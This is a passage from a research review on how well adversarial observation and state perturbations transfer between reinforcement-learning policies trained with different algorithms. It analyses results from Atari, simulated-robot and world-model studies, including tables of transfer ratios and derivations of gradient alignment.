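| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.397 | 0.546 | 0.023 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.659 | 0.019 |
| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.118 | 0.758 | 0.241 | 0.061 |

Noise of the same length did almost nothing, so the directions matter. The loss from changing the algorithm is harder to determine because Korkmaz's table for SA-DDQN does not name the attack method. If it was the elastic-net method, the harm fell by more than half in RoadRunner and stayed the same in BankHeist. If it was the Carlini–Wagner method, the harm in BankHeist rose more than sixfold when the target changed to an agent designed to resist attacks, which would be surprising. In Pong, the agents lost every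 point in either case. Even the impact of 0.659 for a direction from another game is a loss of about 28 points, which would turn a 21–0 win into a return of about −7.

RoadRunner is thus the only game where changing the target seems to have reduced the harm, and even there the cause is unclear, because SA-DDQN agents are meant to resist perturbations from any source. The impact of a white-box attack on the SA-DDQN agent itself is missing. After subtracting the effect of noise from both, the transferred direction would keep 38% of the white-box effect if that impact were 1.0, but 99% if it were 0.4, in which case changing the algorithm would have barely weakened the attack.

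Two features of the procedure could also make the SA-DDQN agents look weaker than they are. First, Korkmaz's limit on the perturbation's length, κ, depends on how much noise an agent tolerates. A more robust agent would allow a larger κ, and a longer perturbation would hide some loss of transfer. Second, SA-DDQN's training limits the change to each pixel, while κ limits the total length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length κ spread evenly over all 28,224 inputs changes each by κ/168, but one concentrated evenly on 100 inputs changes each by κ/10, about 17 times as much. A change of that size could exceed what the agent learned to withstand.

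In RoadRunner, a direction from CrazyClimber harmed the SA-DDQN agent more than one from RoadRunner did. The same pattern appeared without robust training. With the Carlini–Wagner method, a direction from another game harmed the ordinary RoadRunner agent more (0.919) than its own direction did (0.649). So the choice of direction can change the result by as much as the choice of algorithm might, and a comparison between algorithms would need many directions per source. The standard errors in the RoadRunner test are small (0.024 and 0.014), but they describe variation between ten episodes and may leave out most of the variation between directions.

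Korkmaz concluded that ordinary and SA-DDQN agents share "the exact same high-sensitivity directions". The data support only the weaker claim that some directions from ordinary agents also harm SA-DDQN agents. Korkmaz did not report the reverse test, with SA-DDQN as the source. Korkmaz's 2023 paper found that adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several simple image changes. Adding the same pattern to every frame is also a systematic change to the image, so an SA-DDQN agent could fail under it without being sensitive to the same features as the source agent.

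### Robots that start from a bad position

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, by Zikang Xiong and colleagues, compared more algorithms than any of the Atari experiments. It tested three policies for Hopper, six for the two-legged HalfCheetah and five for the four-legged Ant, which gives 56 ordered pairs of source and target. For each robot, every policy was trained with a different algorithm. The policies were saved models from a public collection, so whenever the algorithm changes, the seed changes too, and possibly the network and training time.

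The attack differs from those on Atari policies. Xiong and colleagues record a run in which the robot stays safe, pick a state along it, and slightly change the robot's physical position or velocity. They then let the policy continue and see whether the robot falls or otherwise breaks a safety rule. The Hopper, for example, fails if its height drops to 0.8 or below or it leans too far. They search for changes that cause failures using Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients. It tries some changes, fits a statistical model of how close each came to causing a failure, and uses the model to choose the next ones.

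This perturbation moves the robot itself, and the policy receives a correct reading of its new position. That matters for transfer in two ways. First, the attacker displaces the robot only once, while an observation perturbation usually continues on every frame. Second, a displaced robot may already have too much momentum for any policy to keep it from falling, a possibility Xiong and colleagues note. Such states would transfer perfectly to every target, so their transfer would not show what two networks have in common. An observation perturbation cannot produce them on its own, because a policy that ignored it would act as normal.

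For two of the Hopper targets, the transferable ratios (the shares of the source's failing states in which the target also fails) were:

| Source of the failing states | A2C target | PPO target |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 100% | 13% |
| PPO | 98% | 100% |
| TRPO | 97% | 23% |

All three algorithms learn a policy directly, so this asymmetry occurs within one algorithm family. Hopeless states also can't be the main cause, at least when A2C is the source, because the PPO Hopper stayed up in 87% of the states that made the A2C Hopper fail.

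A simple difference in fragility could produce most of the asymmetry. Let F_A be the set of states from which the A2C Hopper fails and F_P the set from which the PPO Hopper fails. Then

ratio from PPO to A2C = |F_A ∩ F_P| / |F_P|

ratio from A2C to PPO = |F_A ∩ F_P| / |F_A|

The overlap is the same in both ratios, so dividing the first by the second gives |F_A| / |F_P|, which is 0.98/0.13, or about 7.5. If both searches had drawn from the same pool of states, the A2C Hopper would fail from about 7.5 times as many states as the PPO Hopper. The states found against PPO would not need to be especially well chosen to transfer, because nearly all of them would lie inside A2C's much larger set of failures.

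Xiong and colleagues also started each robot from 40,000 randomly perturbed states, which gives a rough check. The A2C Hopper failed from 1.29% of them and the PPO Hopper from 0.41%. This factor of about three is in the expected direction but less than half the expected size. It need not match exactly, since each search followed the states its own policy visited.

A fragile policy's failures can transfer only partly to a sturdier one. At most |F_T| / |F_S| of the source's failing states can make the target fail, where F_S and F_T are the source's and target's sets of failing states. On HalfCheetah, random perturbations made the SAC policy fail in 4.40% of cases and the others in 0.36% to 1.63%, which would cap transfer from SAC at 8% to 37%. The states found against SAC did have low transfer ratios on every other policy. On Ant, random perturbations made the DDPG policy fail in 0.42% of cases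 and the A2C policy in 0.17%, which implies a cap of 40%, but more than 78% of DDPG's failing states also made A2C fail. The guided search must have found states that random sampling seldom reaches.

The Ant and HalfCheetah results include changes of family. DDPG, SAC and TD3 (a modified DDPG that trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate) learn action values from stored play, as DQN does, and train a second network to output an action with a high value. These hybrids are closer to DQN than to PPO. States found against the DDPG Ant transferred at more than 78% to SAC and TD3 and also, across families, to A2C and PPO. States found against the SAC HalfCheetah transferred poorly to A2C, ACKTR (another method that learns a policy directly), PPO and TRPO, but also to DDPG, which is in the same family as SAC. In these examples, the choice of robot and source policy mattered more than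 whether the source and target shared a family.

HalfCheetah had lower ratios than Hopper or Ant overall, although its perturbations had the highest size limit (0.02, compared with 0.001 for Hopper and 0.0075 for Ant). Xiong and colleagues set each limit by raising it until random perturbations made every policy for that robot fail at least once. One very sturdy policy therefore raises the limit for its robot, which makes comparisons between robots less reliable than comparisons between policies for one robot.

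### Four agents that learn a model of their world

*ARB4WM* (June 2026) returned to observation perturbations, with images from simulated robots. Its four Dreamer-family agents all compress each image into an internal state, and they differ mainly in how they learn to do so:

- Dreamer learns to reconstruct the image.
- R2-Dreamer aligns its internal state with the encoded image and penalises redundant features.
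- Dreamer-InfoNCE learns to pick out the matching image from a batch.
- Dreamer-Pro learns to sort images into groups around learned prototypes.

Each agent has one network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. The agents therefore belong to one family, and changing the algorithm changes only one part of the training loss.

The transfer test used the task Reacher Easy and perturbations from MI-FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step several times and carries over momentum from earlier steps. The other three agents received the perturbed images at five perturbation sizes, from ε = 0.02 to 0.16. The transfer drop is measured from a perfect score and equals one minus the scaled area under the curve of score against ε. The curve includes the unperturbed score at ε = 0, so the drop can't quite reach 1. For example, an agent that scores 940 out of 1,000 on clean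 images and zero at all five sizes would have a drop of 0.94.

With Dreamer-InfoNCE as the source, the drops were 0.76 to 0.77, and with Dreamer they were 0.55 to 0.56. Changing the source therefore changed the drop by about 0.2, while changing the target changed it by only about 0.01. For the Hopper policies, by contrast, the A2C target failed in nearly all the states found by attacking either of the other policies. An average over all pairs would hide both patterns.

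Attacks can target different parts of the agent, and *ARB4WM* compared five objectives. The table also shows how many times each was the strongest white-box attack across 80 combinations of agent and task.

| Objective | What the perturbation tries to do | Strongest white-box attack | Average transfer on Reacher Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value suppression | lower the critic's estimate of future reward | 32 of 80 | one of the top two |
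| Policy entropy | make the agent's choice of action more random | 28 of 80 | one of the top two |
| Policy divergence | move the action probabilities away from those on the clean image | 12 of 80 | middle |
| Latent drift | move the internal state away from its clean value | 4 of 80 | middle |
| Dynamics consistency | widen the gap between the state inferred from the image and the state predicted from memory | 4 of 80 | weakest |

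*ARB4WM* suggests that attacks on the value estimate and the policy's entropy transferred best because they exploit weaknesses that are less tied to one agent. That may be right, but these two objectives were also the strongest white-box attacks across the benchmark. A stronger attack can do more harm to another agent even if it loses the same share of its effect in transfer. Dividing each objective's transferred drop by its white-box drop on the same target and task would separate the two explanations.

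The published comparison leaves out the cases where source and target are the same agent, so this division isn't possible for Reacher Easy. The benchmark's overall results can't replace the missing figures. Averaged over the five objectives and ten control tasks, the white-box drop was about 0.62 for R2-Dreamer and 0.67 for Dreamer-InfoNCE, both lower than the 0.76 to 0.77 that transferred from Dreamer-InfoNCE on Reacher Easy. This is much more likely to be because the tasks and attack settings aren't comparable than because perturbations became stronger on another agent.

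The experiment also used only one training run of each agent. Its 20 random seeds vary the evaluation episodes, so they don't show whether a retrained Dreamer-InfoNCE agent would be as good a source. The gap of 0.2 between the two sources might come from how they represent images or from chance differences between training runs.

### Tests that cross from one family to the other

*Precise Key Frames Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 conference paper by Fan and Hao, comes closest to following up the 2017 cross-family test. According to a 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues, attacks designed for DQN in strategy games still had a substantial effect on A2C and PPO policies. Attacks designed for A2C also markedly reduced the return of policies trained with other algorithms, but the attacker had to perturb frames more often.

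Changing the algorithm required extra frames, much as it required a larger ε in 2017. The survey gives no figures for the frames or the returns, so the size of the loss is unclear. Its list of targets for the DQN attacks seems to include another DQN, which would be the same-algorithm baseline that other studies lack, but it gives no figures for that either. It is also unclear from the summary whether the attacker reused the source's perturbations on the target or only its choice of which frames to attack. Only reusing the perturbations would be transfer in the sense of the Atari tests.

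Some recent papers report results across algorithms that are easy to mistake for transfer. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that its attack works on PPO policies in Pong and in a driving task, and takes this as evidence of "generalizability to different RL algorithms". The result shows that the same attack method works against another kind of policy, but not that a perturbation computed from a DQN policy would harm a PPO policy. Wu and colleagues also describe an attack by Xu and colleagues that carries over from one learning algorithm to another, but it changes the environment's dynamics during the victim's training rather than the observations.

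*RoAd-RL* (June 2026) is a benchmark that reports scores for agents from both families (DQN, PPO and SAC) under several attacks and defences, on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and on a highway-driving task. The scores compare how robust the algorithms are but don't measure transfer between them. They still show why a cross-family test needs a white-box measurement on each target. On LunarLander, the PPO policy played at close to the level of a random policy, and small perturbations sometimes improved its score. On the driving task, FGSM left PPO's normalised score at 1.000 with every defence, which apparently means it did no harm. A perturbation from DQN would probably do little to either PPO policy, so an experimenter who tested only the transferred attack could wrongly conclude that perturbations don't transfer between families.

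No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a full set of transfers between PPO, SAC and Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. The comparison below covers results since 2017 and treats DDPG, SAC and TD3 as one family.

| Study | Source | Target | Same family? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korkmaz | Double DQN | SA-DDQN | yes | impact | 0.397 in RoadRunner, 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist |
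| Xiong and colleagues, Hopper | PPO, TRPO | A2C | yes | share of failing physical states | 98%, 97% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Hopper | A2C, TRPO | PPO | yes | share of failing physical states | 13%, 23% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Ant | DDPG | SAC, TD3 | yes | share of failing physical states | above 78% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Ant | DDPG | A2C, PPO | no | share of failing physical states | above 78% |
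| Xiong and colleagues, HalfCheetah | SAC | DDPG | yes | share of failing physical states | low |
| Xiong and colleagues, HalfCheetah | SAC | A2C, ACKTR, PPO, TRPO | no | share of failing physical states | low |
| *ARB4WM* | Dreamer-InfoNCE | three other Dreamer agents | yes | drop from a perfect score | 0.76 to 0.77 |
| *ARB4WM* | Dreamer | three other Dreamer agents | yes | drop from a perfect score | 0.55 to 0.56 |
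| Fan and Hao, as summarised by Wu and colleagues | DQN | A2C, PPO | no | return | substantial harm, no figures |

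## Why is transfer weaker across algorithm families?

Huang and colleagues remarked in 2017 that perturbations do less harm the less the attacker knows about the target, "as one might expect". A perturbation's effect depends on its values and the target network, not on what the attacker knew, so some difference between networks trained by different algorithms must weaken transfer. There are at least five candidates. Researchers have measured parts of several, but apparently nobody has compared the input gradients of a value-learning and a policy-learning network on the same frames, which would be the most direct evidence.

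| Possible cause | What it predicts | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|
| The loss gradients mix the alternative actions differently | Rescaling DQN's outputs before the attack recovers some of the lost harm | Nothing direct; the argument is arithmetic |
| The training data differ | Networks from two families that learn from the same frames transfer about as well as two seeds do | Which frames finished agents reach |
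| The learned features differ | Transfer falls as the networks' internal representations diverge | Representations and saliency, without transfer |
| Targets differ in action margin and sensitivity | Harm is lopsided, even when the gradients align equally well in both directions | Sensitivity, and lopsided transfer between simulated robots |
| Agents differ in skill | The gap narrows between agents with equal scores | Scores, but no transfer test with matched skill |

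### The direction of the loss gradient

The attack raises the same loss for every policy, J = −log p_a\*, where a\* is the action the source prefers. Let z_a be the network's output for action a, which is a Q-value in DQN and an unscaled score in a network that learns a policy, and let p_a be the softmax of these outputs. Then

J = −z_a\* + log Σ_b exp z_b

The gradient of the second term is Σ_b p_b ∇z_b, because differentiating the logarithm divides each exp z_b by their sum, and that ratio is p_b. The probabilities add up to 1, so ∇z_a\* can move inside the sum:

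∇J = Σ_b p_b ∇z_b − ∇z_a\* = Σ_{a ≠ a\*} p_a (∇z_a − ∇z_a\*)

Each bracket is the direction that raises one alternative action relative to the preferred one, and the probabilities determine how much each direction contributes. Two invented examples with six actions show how much these contributions can differ.

| Network | Outputs | Probability of the preferred action | Share of the remaining weight on each alternative |
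|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 93% | 65%, then 9% each |
| DQN | 1.00, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 | 18% | 21%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 19% |

The policy's perturbation pushes mostly towards one alternative, while the DQN's pushes almost equally towards all five. There is some reason to expect this contrast in real networks. A Q-value estimates all the reward still to come, and one move in Pong seldom changes that by much because the next move can correct it. The Q-values of different moves are therefore usually close together. A policy's scores are not tied to the size of the reward, so training can push them far apart. Huang and colleagues trained their A3C policies with a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which should limit this effect.

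The different mix would weaken transfer only slightly in a favourable case, where both networks have the same ∇z for every action and the six gradients are equally long and mutually perpendicular. The two loss gradients then have a cosine of 0.91, so an ℓ2 perturbation would lose 9% of its effect on the target's loss. If the preferred action's output doesn't respond to the input at all, the cosine falls to 0.68.

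Disagreement about the preferred action reduces transfer far more. Suppose the policy ranks "up" first and "down" second, and the DQN ranks them the other way round. Under the same assumptions, the cosine is −0.60, and the perturbation makes the DQN more likely to choose "down", the action it already ranks first. If the two networks agreed on 80% of frames and swapped their top two actions on the rest, the average cosine would be 0.61. Near-ties among the Q-values make such swaps more likely, because small estimation errors then determine which action ranks first.

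This argument rests on made-up gradients, but part of it would be easy to test. Huang and colleagues used a softmax temperature of 1, leaving the Q-values unscaled. Dividing the DQN outputs above by 0.02 before the softmax would put 64% of the weight on the second-best action, about the same as in the policy. If the mix matters, DQN's perturbations should then do more harm to PPO policies.

The closest thing to evidence comes from Inkawhich and colleagues, who trained a model to predict the target's actions. This imitator ends in a softmax and is trained with a classification loss, so its outputs resemble a policy's, but its perturbations harmed DQN targets about as much as those from a second DQN. The type of output therefore seems to matter little when the source has learned to imitate the target. A PPO policy trained separately, without imitating the DQN, would presumably disagree with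 it more often.

### Replayed play and fresh play

DQN trains on a replay memory that mixes the agent's recent play with play by earlier, worse versions of it, whereas A3C, TRPO and PPO train on the agent's latest play and then discard it. Training constrains a network only on frames similar to its training frames, and its gradients on other frames could point in almost any direction. Two networks whose training frames overlap little might therefore respond quite differently to the same pixel change.

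*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compared the frames that trained agents reach. Its collection covers seven algorithms on 55 games. A2C and IMPALA learn a policy, while DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X (a DQN variant that collects experience with many copies of the agent) learn action values. The other two, evolution strategies (ES) and a genetic algorithm, try random changes to the weights instead of computing gradients through the network.

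On 13 of the games, the researchers trained a classifier to identify from a single frame which of seven algorithms had produced it. Its average F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five games, compared with about 0.14 for random guessing. In Seaquest, the classifier most often confused A2C with the two evolutionary methods. A map of the game's memory showed that A2C and ES, one of the evolutionary methods, visited similar states because they had settled on the same mediocre strategy, while Ape-X visited a distinct part of the game.

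Agents from different algorithms thus reach recognisably different frames, and in Seaquest the difference was between methods that search for a policy directly and a method that learns values. The classifier's scores may exaggerate these differences. The researchers tested it on a fifth of the frames, and if frames from one run were in both the training and test sets, it could have learned to recognise individual runs. Different seeds of the same algorithm would produce that effect too.

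The frames a finished agent sees are also only a rough guide to its training data. Shared data alone doesn't guarantee full transfer either. Behzadan and Munir's two DQNs learned from the same stored play, yet some perturbations failed to affect the second network. Training a DQN and a policy-learning network on one fixed set of recorded play would test this cause better, though algorithms such as PPO are not designed to learn from old recordings.

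### What the networks represent

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained a DQN agent and a PPO agent on a simulated copy of a maze that neuroscientists had built for mice, with six two-way choices on the route to the goal. The two networks had the same layers up to their outputs and received the same overhead images of the maze, and both solved it. The researchers then recorded each network's internal activations at every position and computed the cosine similarity between its activations at each pair of positions.

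Two positions are equivalent if the maze has the same structure from both once the moves are relabelled, so both are worth the same future reward. Two positions can also share a best move without being equivalent. In the DQN, activations were similar for equivalent positions and much less so for positions with the same best move. In PPO the pattern was reversed. Overlap between the two kinds of pair can't explain this, because 2.4% of all pairs are equivalent, 30% share a best move, and only 5% of the pairs that share a best move are equivalent. The result fits the training objectives, since DQN has to predict future reward, which is equal at equivalent positions, while PPO's loss mostly shapes the choice of move.

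The DQN and PPO agents differed in their training data as well as their objective, since DQN learned from replayed experience and PPO from fresh experience. To separate the two factors, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA(n), which learns action values like DQN but from its own fresh experience like PPO. In a smaller version of the maze, where they also retrained the other two agents, the SARSA(n) agent's activations followed the DQN pattern. The objective, not the source of the data, shaped the representation, at least in this maze. This is the best evidence that networks differ by algorithm family and not just by individual algorithm.

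This is only indirect evidence about perturbations. The pattern was weaker in Pong, where the researchers compared top-to-bottom mirror images of the screen. PPO grouped frames by action most strongly in the later layers, which in Pong were the layers that produce the action. The early layers, which turn pixels into features, could still respond to much the same things in both networks.

Two networks with similar activations may also have different input gradients. They could have identical activations on every frame of a game and still respond in opposite ways when one background pixel changes by 0.001, because no frame in the game contains such a change. Checking for this would require recording activations on slightly perturbed frames.

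Saliency measures how much each part of the input affects the output, so it is closer to what an attack uses. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN (a DQN variant that learns a distribution of future rewards) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They added up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and found profiles specific to each algorithm. In Breakout, they related these profiles to how well the agents coped with colour changes to the bricks, the score display or the wall.

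If one network's gradient lies mostly on the bricks and another's on the ball, a perturbation from the first uses much of its budget on pixels that hardly affect the second. This would explain weaker transfer across families only if A2C's profile is closer to PPO's than to DQN's. If the four profiles were unrelated, transfer should be weak between any two algorithms, even within a family.

In the first layer, which receives the perturbation directly, A2C has more in common with DQN than with the evolutionary methods, although it played Seaquest much as they did. Such and colleagues found that the filters of A2C, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X all gave more weight to the newest of the four input frames, and that filters in gradient-trained networks sometimes resembled edge detectors. Evolved networks had less regular filters with no preference for the newest frame, even when they played as well as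 the gradient-trained ones.

### Margins and sensitivity

A perturbation can also do less harm to one target than to another even when it aligns equally well with both targets' gradients. Poor alignment alone cannot make transfer much stronger from one policy to another than in reverse, because the cosine between their gradients on a given frame is the same whichever network is the source. Unequal action margins can cause this asymmetry. The table compares two hypothetical policies, where perturbations made on either one keep 30% of their white-box effect when applied to the other.

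| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Action margin | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Sum of absolute gradient entries | 300 | 300 |
| ε at which a white-box attack changes the action | 0.0007 | 0.0033 |
| ε at which the other policy's perturbation changes the action | 0.0022 | 0.0111 |

At an ε of 0.004, white-box attacks succeed against both policies. The perturbation computed against B also changes A's action, but the one computed against A doesn't change B's. This is only because B's action is harder to change, but a matrix of such results would make it look as if B produced better perturbations.

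Algorithm families may well differ in how sensitive they are to perturbations. In the 2017 study, DQN was the most susceptible of the three algorithms. Such and colleagues found a similar pattern with random noise. As the noise grew, agents that represent a policy directly lost a smaller share of their clean scores than value-based agents did. The researchers warn that the value-based agents played better to begin with, so the comparison does not separate sensitivity from skill.

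Sensitivity also varies widely within one algorithm. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compared ordinary PPO agents with PPO agents trained against worst-case perturbations of their observations.

| Robot and ε | PPO training | Return without attack | Lowest return under six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | ordinary | 5,048 | −213 |
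| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | against perturbations | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | ordinary | 3,081 | 79 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | against perturbations | 2,101 | 1,001 |

One HalfCheetah agent lost 5,261 points and the other lost 333. These are white-box losses and do not measure alignment. But an experimenter who attacked both agents with perturbations from a DQN-like source could easily mistake a difference between the targets for an effect of the source.

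But fragility doesn't fully explain the lopsided transfer between simulated robots. If the A2C Hopper failed from many more states than the PPO Hopper, a search for failures should have succeeded more often against A2C. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, the guided search caused failures in 5.27% of its simulations of the PPO Hopper and only 2.18% for A2C, the reverse of the order under random perturbations. Perhaps the PPO Hopper fails in a few small regions, which the search found and then sampled repeatedly, and the A2C Hopper fails in a much larger region that contains them. That would fit all the figures, but it is a guess.

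### Unequal skill

A weak agent makes a poor source and, as a target, has little return to lose. Huang and colleagues discarded weak policies for this reason, but they appear to have compared each policy only with the best one for the same game and algorithm. Every A3C policy in a game could pass that test and still play much worse than every DQN policy. This concern is realistic, since A2C settled on a mediocre strategy in Such and colleagues' Seaquest experiments.

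The robot experiments have the same problem, since the 2020 paper describes PPO on HalfCheetah as not well trained. In the PPO comparison above, the more robust agents also played worse, so choosing the most skilled agents as targets would also have selected less robust ones.

Skill could also explain a result that looks like an effect of the objective. Inkawhich and colleagues suggested that their value estimator was a weaker source than the imitator because it was less accurate. They noted that Atari rewards are sparse and variable, and that better models had produced more transferable perturbations in research on classifiers. They didn't test this, which would only have required comparing value estimators at several stages of training.

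The Atari collection could be used to test transfer between families at roughly equal skill. For the algorithms they trained themselves, Such and colleagues did at least three runs per game and saved agents at set points, including when an agent reached human-level play. Perturbations could be exchanged between A2C and Ape-X agents saved at human level, though the networks would still differ slightly because Ape-X uses the dueling design.

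### If the environment decides

The strongest argument against all five causes is that a policy's weak points come from the game. Any network that wins at Pong has to respond to a ball a few pixels wide, and a small change in the ball's apparent position can change the best move. The algorithm affects how the network turns the ball's position into an output, but the ball matters under any algorithm. If this is right, changing the algorithm should reduce transfer little more than changing the seed does. Korkmaz makes a version of this argument in claiming that sensitive directions belong to the environment. Inkawhich and colleagues propose something close to it, that the source only needs to extract features in a way similar to the target.

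Attacks found on one model can still work against policies trained with a different algorithm. In a 2017 study, ℓ1 perturbations computed on a policy trained with another algorithm were nearly as effective as white-box ones in most games. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a model to predict the next frame, with no output for actions or rewards, and its perturbations harmed both DQN and PPO agents. For the simulated Ant, more than 78% of the failing states found against a DDPG policy also made every other policy fail, including A2C and PPO from the other family.

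Other evidence suggests that the sensitive directions also depend on the policy. In 2017 experiments with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, perturbations from a policy trained with another algorithm did less harm than those from a policy trained with the same algorithm and another seed. States that defeated the SAC policy in HalfCheetah seldom defeated any other policy. In Pong, perturbations from one DQN produced an agreement of 0.37 with a second DQN and 0.01 with the remaining policies. Those two figures should have been close if the game fixed the sensitive directions in detail.

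Neither set of results isolates the effect of the algorithm family. On HalfCheetah, losses were as severe within SAC's family as outside it, and the high Ant figures come from moving the robot itself rather than perturbing its observations. The evidence against the environment view mostly shows that individual policies differ, whatever their family.

Both views could be true of the same two networks, with the game determining where policies are sensitive and training determining their responses everywhere else. In the earlier example, where the signs always match only on the 1% of inputs around the ball, an ℓ∞ perturbation keeps 20% of its white-box effect. An ℓ1 perturbation with an ε of 0.001 changes only a few dozen inputs, and if all of them are among the 282 around the ball, it keeps its full effect.

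That would explain why the gap between algorithms in the 2017 results nearly vanished under the ℓ1 limit, but nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis about gradients. One test would be to count the matching gradient signs between a DQN and a PPO network, separately for the ball, the paddles and the background. Repeating the count for two DQNs would show how much of any mismatch comes from the algorithm family.

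## Does the way a perturbation is made change how well it transfers?

The harm a perturbation does to a second policy depends on the attack as well as on the two networks. An attacker can take one gradient step or many, change every pixel slightly or a few pixels a lot, and compute the perturbation from one source policy or several.

A perturbation that fits its source policy closely may transfer worse. The source's loss depends partly on patterns that the target also uses and partly on quirks of the source's weights. An attack designed only to raise the source's loss does not favor the shared patterns, so extra computation may go into exploiting the quirks, which does not affect the target.

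### One gradient step or many

The iterative version of FGSM splits its single step into T smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ))

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe a dilemma between the two. One step "underfits" the source because it treats the loss as linear over the whole distance. Many steps "overfit" it, because they can end in a poor local maximum that other networks don't have. Their remedy, the momentum method, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

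gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

With μ = 0, this is the plain iterative method. A larger μ reduces the influence of a direction that appears in only one step's gradient. The table shows how often perturbations made on the image classifier Inception v3 fooled it and three other networks.

| Method | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
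|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Dong and colleagues also used the other three networks as sources, which gives 12 ordered pairs. The one-step attack transferred better than the plain iterative attack in 10 pairs, and the momentum attack transferred best in all 12. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) describes a later variant that further raised success rates on image classifiers.

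Inkawhich and colleagues compared the momentum method with a single gradient step on DQN and PPO agents playing Atari games. They took the gradients from a separately trained agent and from their three proxy models. The single step did as well or better, although they had expected the same gain from momentum.

They suggest that the momentum method overfits its source after all. Their proxy models have different loss functions from the agents, so a perturbation tailored to one loss works poorly on the other. The separately trained agent has the same loss as the target, so in that case they attribute the overfitting to differences in the data the agents gathered, which may also weaken transfer between seeds.

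This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and another is possible. If the loss is close to linear within ε, the gradient's signs hardly change between steps, so T steps of ε/T add up to almost the same perturbation as one step of ε. The noise-trained targets may have been smooth enough for this. In that case, momentum would have added little, and overfitting wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

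White-box results on other Atari agents are consistent with this. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked DQN agents in five games with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative method that keeps the result within ε. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 on a mixture of lost return, changed actions and how few frames it needed. With attacks at uniformly distributed moments, PGD scored 0.04 higher than FGSM in Pong and Boxing, 0.03 higher in Ms. Pac-Man, the same in Fishing Derby and 0.03 lower in Seaquest. Repeated steps helped much less here than on Inception v3, where the increase was from 72.3% to 100%, although the measures aren't directly comparable.

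The iterative method can also produce a smaller perturbation. If a pixel's gradient is positive in seven of ten steps of size ε/10 and negative in three, the pixel ends 0.4ε from its starting value. If half the pixels behaved like this and the gradients of the rest never changed sign, the average change would be 0.7ε. Against a target that is equally sensitive to all pixels, the perturbation would lose 30% of its effect for a reason unrelated to overfitting. Measuring the average pixel change for each method would show whether this matters in practice.

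### Two ways to find the smallest perturbation

FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most harm. The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net methods look for the smallest change that makes the policy choose another action. As Korkmaz applies them, with s the clean input and s′ the perturbed one, they minimise

- Carlini–Wagner: c · J(s′) + ‖s′ − s‖₂²
- elastic-net: c · J(s′) + λ₁‖s′ − s‖₁ + λ₂‖s′ − s‖₂²

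where J is a cost that falls as the attack gets closer to succeeding. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced the elastic-net method for image classifiers. After each gradient step it undoes any pixel change below a threshold and reduces the others by that threshold. The result is a sparser perturbation, and without the ℓ1 term the method reduces to Carlini–Wagner.

The smallest perturbation that fools the source barely crosses its decision boundary, so it can fall short of a target whose boundary is slightly further away. For the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the distance between the two models' boundaries was about a fifth of the distance from the input to the source's boundary. Both methods therefore have a setting, which Chen and colleagues call the "attack transferability parameter", that makes the attack continue past the boundary by a chosen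 margin.

Korkmaz also removes this problem by rescaling perturbations to a fixed ℓ2 length, so the two methods' perturbations differ only in direction. The table gives the impact in three tests: computing a new perturbation for every frame, adding one perturbation from the same game to all frames, and adding one from a policy for another game.

| Game | New for every frame: elastic-net | Carlini–Wagner | One from the same game: elastic-net | Carlini–Wagner | One from another game: elastic-net | Carlini–Wagner |
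|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.118 | 0.496 | 0.022 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.646 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.036 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.038 | 0.612 | 0.019 | 0.910 | 0.304 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.966 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.919 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.334 | 0.517 | 0.228 | 0.312 | 0.017 |

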